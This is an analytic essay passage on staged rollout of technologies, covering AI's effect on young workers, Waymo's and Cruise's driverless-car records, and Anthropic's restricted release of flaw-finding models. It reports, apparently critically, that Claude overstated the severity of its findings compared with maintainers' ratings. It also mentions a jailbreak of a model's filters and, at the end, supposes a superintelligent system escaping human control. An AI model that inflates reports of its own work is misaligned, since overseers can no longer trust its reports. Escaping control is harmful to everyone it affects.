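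This does not mean that AI put 19% of these young people out of work. If 1,000 of them start in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and 105 of those in exposed jobs then take other jobs instead, exposed jobs will have 895 workers, 19% fewer than the 1,105 in other jobs, yet all 2,000 people will still be working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, so some of the gap may be a shift like the one from switchboards to typing and restaurant work.

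The cause is also in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates. The 2025 estimate controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze would not explain it. But a firm short of money might cut junior programmers before junior accountants, and that would look like an effect of AI. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other studies found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so any decline before then must have had another cause.

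Others blame remote work. Many exposed jobs are easy to do from home, and firms may avoid hiring beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. Remote work could still explain part of it.

Some studies find almost no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. Using AI chatbots had no detectable effect on the workers' pay or hours, and the study could rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. But it followed people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss people firms never hired. Its data also end in 2024, when AI systems could do much less. The Danish result is therefore compatible with a gap among young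 Americans that has grown since then.

If AI is the cause, the loss so far has fallen on different people than it did in the telephone exchanges. A cutover eliminated most of a town's operator jobs overnight, including those of women who had done the work for years. Firms adopting AI can shrink more gradually by not replacing people who leave, which protects experienced staff but leaves fewer openings for beginners. Young people can usually change careers more easily than 40-year-olds, provided other employers want them. In the 1920s and 1930s, offices provided many of those other jobs for young women. Automatic exchanges couldn't do office tasks such as typing letters, but AI can do a good deal of the office work that a young programmer might turn to next.

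## Introducing driverless cars city by city

Postponing an automatic telephone exchange did callers little harm, but postponing a car that drives more safely than people do can lead to more deaths, because human drivers keep causing fatal crashes in the meantime. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), and human error causes over 90% of crashes.

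In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated what waiting would cost. They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the user chooses the inputs: how much people drive, how fast ordinary cars become safer, how quickly driverless cars spread, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then estimates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars. RAND's article gives two examples:

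| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when first sold | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Driving 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1,100,000 | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves compared introducing driverless cars early with waiting, across 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting never saved more lives in the long term.

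The first years contribute little to this result. If cars that are 10% safer drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent about 185 of 37,000 deaths a year. If cars that are 90% safer drove 80% of all miles, they would prevent about 26,600. The early policy does better mainly because people take decades to replace their cars, so starting later delays the years when driverless cars would prevent the most deaths. The assumption that driverless cars improve faster the more people use them also favors the early policy.

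The early example is already wrong as a forecast, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and by 2026 most driverless cars were still company-owned taxis. A representative of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative", according to Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, though RAND says this had no influence on the work. Kalra and Groves conceded that waiting might cause few additional deaths if the cars improved quickly without wide use, but they thought this implausible.

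### How many miles a trial needs

If a car causes r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that its cars' rate is no higher than r, a company has to drive them without a death for enough miles that this chance falls to 5%. That happens when rm = ln 20, or about 3, so m is about 3/r.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

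Trials can be much shorter for more frequent harms. The first three rates below are for human drivers in the cities where the taxi company Waymo operates, and the last is the national rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
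| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A single death along the way raises the last figure to about 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate is only 20% below that of human drivers, showing that they are safer takes roughly 5 billion miles. A trial in one city can therefore show whether the cars injure people too often, but not that their death rate is low.

The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor how people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But a driverless car gets new software many times a year, and a company that expands will use it on new kinds of road. A hundred million miles on city streets is weak evidence of how the same car will perform on a freeway.

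### Waymo's expansion and crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

In a new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist behind the wheel. It then removes the specialist and carries only employees, later invites people from a waiting list, and finally opens the service to everyone. In Dallas and Houston, six months passed between the first invitations and the full opening, according to Waymo, and about 250,000 people rode in the two cities during that time. Phasing has fewer drawbacks here than in many other reforms, because driverless cars can share the road with human drivers and each one that replaces a worse driver prevents crashes immediately.

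By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares them with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
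|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers found similar results after 56.7 million miles, including 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025). Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance.

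Waymo produced these figures about its own product, but other researchers can check them against the crash reports it has to file with the federal government. The choice of comparison group matters more than the crash counts. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that average crash rates include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so matching the average is a low standard. With the adjustment, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than a careful driver who has half as many as the average.

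About 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided come from the San Francisco area, where the human crash rate it uses is more than three times the one for Phoenix. An error in the San Francisco rate would therefore change the total considerably. But the reduction was 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles, so San Francisco alone can't account for the overall reduction. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The figures therefore don't measure how the cars would do on country roads or in snow.

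Raw crash counts are much less useful. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the American trucking trade publication Land Line, reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November. But Waymo runs by far the largest driverless fleet in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year while its crash rate per mile fell.

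Cars with a low injury rate can still drive dangerously. Passing a stopped school bus, for example, endangers children but usually injures nobody, so it hardly affects crash statistics. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they drove past stopped school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 such violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software. In November 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether the repair had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

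### Whether early use made the cars safer

Waymo's record also tests Kalra and Groves's assumption that large improvements need wide use. By December 2023, after only 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to The Verge Today. Waymo reported a reduction of 82% at 170 million miles, and the figure was the same at 220 million, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and at 271 million. The reduction in serious-injury crashes grew from 92% to 95%, but these crashes are so rare that one or two could explain the change.

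The earliest figure isn't strictly comparable with the later ones, because Waymo has since changed its methods and moved into new areas. Later software may also have kept the rate steady on harder streets. Still, Waymo seems to have gained most of its advantage while its fleet was still in the hundreds of cars. Even its total mileage through June 2026 is less than a ten-thousandth of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year.

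This is close to the case that Kalra and Groves thought implausible. If other companies can do the same, waiting for much safer cars would lead to fewer deaths than the 520,000 in RAND's example. But Waymo also learned by carrying passengers in a few cities, which a ban on imperfect cars might have prevented. This small-scale use gave it much of the experience that Kalra and Groves expected to come only from selling cars to everyone.

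Waymo's cars now beat even the 75% threshold for injury crashes, though this hasn't yet been shown for deaths. On the streets where that record applies, Waymo avoided about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, so a delay that prevented 100 million miles of its driving there would lead to roughly 310 more. The true number would be lower, because taxis drive some of their miles empty.

### California's permits and the freeway ban

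California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for three stages. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can offer rides to the public. Rules adopted in April 2026 require it to drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its cars and operations are safe. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, six had permits to test without one, and three had received permits to deploy driverless cars.

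The mileage requirement provides very little evidence of safety. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, 50,000 miles of driving would produce 0.19 injury crashes on average, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have an 83% chance of having none. A car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the assurance, and its quality depends on how well officials can question what a company tells them.

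Regulators can also stage the introduction of driverless cars by location. Automotive Fleet reported that Waymo's first permit for driverless testing in California covered parts of five towns south of San Francisco. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's territory to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo's service in San Diego still needed approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission.

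Waymo began offering freeway rides in California that month. Its cars drove onto closed freeways at least 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco area, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026, recalled 3,871 cars in June, changed the software and returned to freeways in July.

The repair didn't work well enough. Waymo cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November the DMV banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides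 in other states too.

A limited trial can catch mistakes this frequent. Waymo might have learned before July whether the repair worked by testing its cars in mock construction zones, without putting any road workers at risk. To return, it must now show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV's statement doesn't include a required number of tests or miles, so the decision will depend heavily on the department's judgement.

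The April 2026 rules made such a narrow ban easier. They let the DMV impose targeted restrictions on a fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. A company can also have its permit restricted or suspended if its cars enter an area that emergency services have closed, according to Automotive Fleet.

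### Cruise

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors (GM), went through the same permit stages as Waymo in the same city and failed. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then, enough to compare their rate of common injuries with that of human drivers, but far too few to reveal every way a car might respond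 after a crash.

Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the agency learned about the dragging from another government body. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had meant to play the whole video but had trouble with their internet connection. The employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

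The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October 2023, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the collision was not the only reason. But Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service in its main market, and regulators had good reason to doubt what it told them.

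### Consent and backlash

People who walk or drive near a driverless car never agreed to take part in a trial. They never agreed to share the road with new human drivers either. Kalra said in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that society sets a fairly low standard for those drivers because they need practice to improve. But unlike a teenager's bad habits, a software fault can affect thousands of cars, and the company that takes the risk hopes to profit from it. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the federal board that investigates transport accidents, told CBS News in 2025 that driverless cars should meet a higher standard.

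If Waymo's figures are roughly right, pedestrians are now safer near its cars than near human drivers. But people in the first test areas couldn't know that in advance, and a taxi that drives into a closed lane puts road workers at risk without benefiting them. Since a company can't ask everyone on a public road for permission, officials have to decide on their behalf. San Francisco's city officials opposed the August 2023 expansion, but the state had the authority to decide. Officials' approval is a poor substitute for consent if a company hides what went wrong, so Cruise's silence about the dragging was almost as serious as the software fault.

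A bad enough failure could also delay a safer technology for years. Kalra thinks the best time to introduce driverless cars is somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a public backlash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. Suppose expanding a year earlier would prevent 500 deaths, while a backlash would cause 10,000. An extra year of testing is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a backlash by more than five percentage points.

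So far, failures have mostly damaged the company responsible. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber stopped its tests there and later sold its driverless-car business. Waymo still opened its public service in Arizona in 2020. Waymo also kept growing after the Cruise collision, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. A comparable failure at Waymo would probably do more damage now that it dominates the American market. Waymo's service on other streets continued despite the freeway ban, with over half a million trips a week.

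## Releasing AI models that can find software flaws

An AI model that finds software flaws protects nobody until someone repairs them, and an attacker with the same model can exploit them immediately. By contrast, a driverless car that is safer than human drivers starts preventing crashes on its first day. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model that found serious flaws faster than people could fix them, and the company had to decide who should get access first.

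Defenders have more to do than attackers. A program's maintainers have to check that a reported flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and release it. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the fix. For example, on 16 October 2026 the developers of Pillow, a widely used image-handling tool, released a fix for a critical flaw. Ten days later, according to GitLab's *Pillow CVE-2026-112900* (2026), several common versions of Linux still had no fix in their own packages, although the flaw had been public for a week. GitLab knew of no attacks using the flaw.

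Companies are slow to install available fixes. Their median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had seen an attacker produce a working attack nine hours after a flaw became public. This is one unusually fast case, reported by a firm that sells protection, but a company that takes six weeks to patch is also exposed to much slower attackers.

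In the long run such models should make software safer, because developers can find flaws before releasing a program. Any spike in harm would come earlier, while people are finding flaws quickly and repairing them slowly. Axios describes a gap of two to three years between when attackers start automating and when defenders benefit. Never releasing the models would leave the old flaws in place for anyone who found them by other means.

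### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

OpenAI set the precedent for holding back a model in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote fairly convincing text. In February it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

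OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and could not take back any of them because anyone could copy the files. The delay gave researchers time to study misuse and to work on detecting machine-written text, but there was nothing to repair. Companies now usually keep their most capable models on their own computers, so they can choose who uses them and withdraw access later. The danger is also less speculative, because Anthropic could point to flaws its model had already found, and a delay gives people time to fix them.

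On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make this model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had found another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". This follows the same order as building homes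 and clinics before closing a psychiatric hospital.

Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that by 22 May the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The report gives no total for the partners' fixes. Outsiders can't easily check the figure of 10,000, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

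The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and judged 91% real and 62% both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic wrote that progress, once limited by finding flaws, was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them.

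It also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched. Because 86% of the reported flaws were still open, the eventual average is likely to be much longer.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. It repeated that patching was the bottleneck and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

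### Fable 5 and the government's order

Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, which *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) calls the first model of this class that ordinary users could try. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with filters meant to block misuse. Anthropic said that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the filters for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch, which is hard to reconcile with its 2 June statement.

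On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

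Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's filters. It said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. The government feared that hostile users could get past the filters, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a way to bypass them broadly, so the dispute was mainly about how much protection is enough.

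The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had ended. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to let federal authorities test its leading models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. During the suspension, flaws went unfixed and rivals kept developing their own models, so 18 days of the head start were partly wasted.

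The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk. It staged the release by function as well as by user. It reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers, and the version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

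Anthropic took a similar step on 6 October, when it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals. Applicants who qualify can use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer filters, and the Glasswing partners move to a level called "Specialized Access". Defenders and attackers may ask the model to do the same thing, so such a programme depends on telling them apart, and the checks on applicants matter as much as the filters.

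### What a head start is worth

Suppose the number of unfixed flaws halves every h months while only defenders have the model. After a head start of L months, the fraction still unfixed is 2^(−L/h).

| Halving time h | 3-month head start | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

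With a head start (L) of six months, one eighth of the flaws remain if h is 2 months, and half remain if h is 6 months. The share remaining depends only on L/h, so repairing flaws twice as fast reduces it as much as doubling the head start. Faster repair is usually the better choice, because rivals largely determine how long a head start can last, and a longer wait keeps people outside the programme from using the model to check their own software.

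Programmers also keep adding new flaws, which strengthens the case for fast repair. If they add n a month, the stock settles at n·h/ln 2 (ln 2 is about 0.69). Suppose there are 1,000 flaws at the start, programmers add 50 a month and h is 6. The stock then falls to 716 after six months and 575 after twelve, but it can never fall below 433, however long the head start lasts. If repair is twice as fast, so that h is 3, the stock falls to 412 after six months, which is lower than it could ever get at the slower pace.

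Harm may fall more slowly than the number of flaws. If a company's staff fix seven of the eight serious flaws in its system, an attacker can still get in through the eighth. Companies therefore still need measures that limit the damage from a break-in.

Assuming a steady halving time is also optimistic when a few volunteers do the repairs. A team that can fix five flaws a month will fix five whether it has 10 reports waiting or 500. Private employers in Aghion and Blanchard's model had the same limited capacity to absorb new arrivals, and the problem gets worse when a new AI model increases the number of reports for every team at once.

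### Repairs since May

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for reports and patches in May. These figures exclude the flaws the partners found in their own code.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
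| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100 a month, so the number of open reports tripled. At that rate of patching, clearing the open reports would take nearly four years. Even if half were duplicates or false alarms, it would take nearly two years, far longer than the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected before its rivals caught up. Anthropic had also reported fewer than one in seven of the possible flaws. But many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

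The figures also give a rough idea of h. Even if every patch after 22 May fixed a flaw that Anthropic had reported by then, 967 of the 1,499 flaws open on that date would still have been open on 2 November. That implies a halving time of about eight and a half months, so a six-month head start would leave about 61% of the flaws open, and people who hadn't installed the patches would still be exposed to the rest. The true halving time is longer if some of the patches fixed flaws reported later, and shorter if many of the early reports were false alarms.

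Companies can patch their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a model that was already public to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software, without waiting for volunteers to act on reports.

The project's most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, and said this looked like "a staggering failure". He took this count from a detailed ledger that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. Over the same two months, the total of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629, so repairs had probably not stalled. But Garrity is right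 that the mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard makes Anthropic's claims hard to check.

His criticism of the reports' quality is more convincing. Outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real flaws, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that check. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, and nine were still undecided. Many people had already searched curl's code for flaws, so its results may be worse than average. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also found that Claude exaggerated how serious its findings were. Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical,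 while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

Every false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can request, but the projects have to check the results themselves. Anthropic said its own staff could not review findings fast enough. This gets reports to maintainers sooner but doesn't give them more time to deal with them. Paying people to check and fix flaws would help more directly, and so would having the model supply a tested fix with each report.

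### Whether attacks have increased

The best evidence so far doesn't show a clear spike in exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws first reported as exploited in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws rose by 45%. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, close to Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025.

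The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day they were made public fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. That share should have risen if criminals were using AI to find flaws that nobody else knew about, though some such attacks may not be known yet.

Another measure, the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation, looks worse. It fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but the surge in published flaws could also lower the median, because more of the flaws available to attack are now recent. Attackers can also do more harm without exploiting a larger share of the flaws, because defenders have to deal with the total number, which rose.

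Other security companies report a sharper deterioration. Rapid7 (2026) said that "newly exploited vulnerabilities" jumped from 8% to 40% in the second quarter of 2026. This percentage can rise because attackers use old flaws less, so the jump doesn't necessarily mean five times as many attacks. Exploitation was also rising before Mythos Preview existed. Rapid7 (2026) had found that attackers exploited 146 serious new flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Verizon's 2026 report, as summarised in Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, found that exploiting flaws had become the most common way into an organisation and accounted for 31% of breaches. Blaming Mythos Preview for this earlier rise would be the same mistake as blaming a reform for a recession that began before it.

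Officials have mostly warned about the backlog of unfixed flaws. Michael Duffy, the acting chief information security officer of the US government, said at the Black Hat security conference that it was larger than ever. In E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*, Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicts "a really, really rocky road" before the benefits arrive. He blames years of underinvestment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends fixing some of the most dangerous flaws within three days, much faster than the median company does.

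Garrity concludes that the danger has been real but modest and that companies have exaggerated it. Of the 442 published flaws that he credited to Anthropic by November, attackers had exploited two. But the developers of much of this software had a chance to fix the flaws before details came out, so the number could be low because this head start worked. His broader figures end in June, when Mythos was still restricted and Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. They can't show what happens when many people have such a model without strong filters.

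A better test will come when other developers release comparable models. If the danger is real, attacks on previously unknown flaws should increase soon afterwards, especially in software that nobody checked during the head start. If they don't increase even there, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

### Who gets the head start

Project Glasswing gave Anthropic, a private company, a good deal of power over other people's security. Its 11 launch partners were all American, and a bank that competes with JPMorganChase might reasonably ask why its rival was included and it was not. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that one company now knew how to attack almost every well-known software project. That knowledge also makes Anthropic a more valuable target for thieves.

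Choosing partners by how many people depend on them is still a sensible way to reduce total harm. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects, which would answer the objection better than adding more partners. Government control isn't automatically fairer. The June order excluded people by nationality with no public explanation, and when the government began to relax it, American organisations got access back first.

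Small organisations benefit when a partner fixes software that they use, but only if they install the update. They often have no security staff, and nobody may be checking the specialised programs they rely on. Suppose half of all flaws are in software that partners repair, where the number of flaws halves every month, and the other half are in software where it halves every twelve months. After six months 36% of the flaws remain, and 98% of those are in the software that is repaired more slowly. The average looks good because the large companies have nearly finished, but attackers can still target everyone else.

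Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to such tools. By then it had given access to about 200 organisations. Giving more people access protects more software but also makes it more likely that someone will leak or misuse the model. Free help with installing updates carries no such risk, and would probably do more for a small hospital than a model that finds hundreds of flaws the hospital can't fix.

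Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, limit how long any restriction can work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that these models would match the leading ones at finding flaws in "something like six months". Criminals could then use them cheaply and without leaving evidence on a company's computers, and nobody could withdraw the files. This deadline makes repairs more urgent, but a temporary restriction is still useful because every flaw that people repair before then leaves one fewer for criminals to find.

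Stamos was unsure whether one head start would be enough. If Mythos Preview can find most of the flaws that matter, defenders have a huge but finite number to fix. But if each new model reveals kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, the number of known flaws will jump with every release, and defenders will need a head start each time. The faster new models arrive, the less time defenders will have to finish one round of repairs before the next.

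The restriction also benefits Anthropic commercially. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and free credits can turn partners into paying customers. Anthropic listed prices for use after the credits ran out, and by the time it restored Fable 5 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, Stamos called the project "really necessary", and Mozilla's 271 fixes had value beyond advertising. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on which flaws matter. Anthropic could address much of the suspicion by publishing how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners have fixed, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

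## When to build and deploy superintelligent AI

A few months' head start gives programmers time to repair software before attackers have the same AI model. Some researchers apply similar reasoning to superintelligence and ask how long its developers should wait before building or releasing it. The possible harm is far greater, because a system that escapes human control could kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake. Waiting could also lead to deaths, if superintelligence would cure diseases that kill tens of millions of people a year.

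### Growth that pays for safety

In the simplest model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, risk depends only on the level of technology. A fuller version adds a planner who can give up some consumption to make technology safer. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential output that people consume, they consume A·x, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

k·A^α·x^β.

Here k sets the overall scale, α is how steeply risk rises with technology, and β is how steeply it falls as people give up consumption. The model requires β to exceed α, so a society can always become safer by spending all its growth on safety. For example, with α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A while keeping consumption constant halves both x and the risk.

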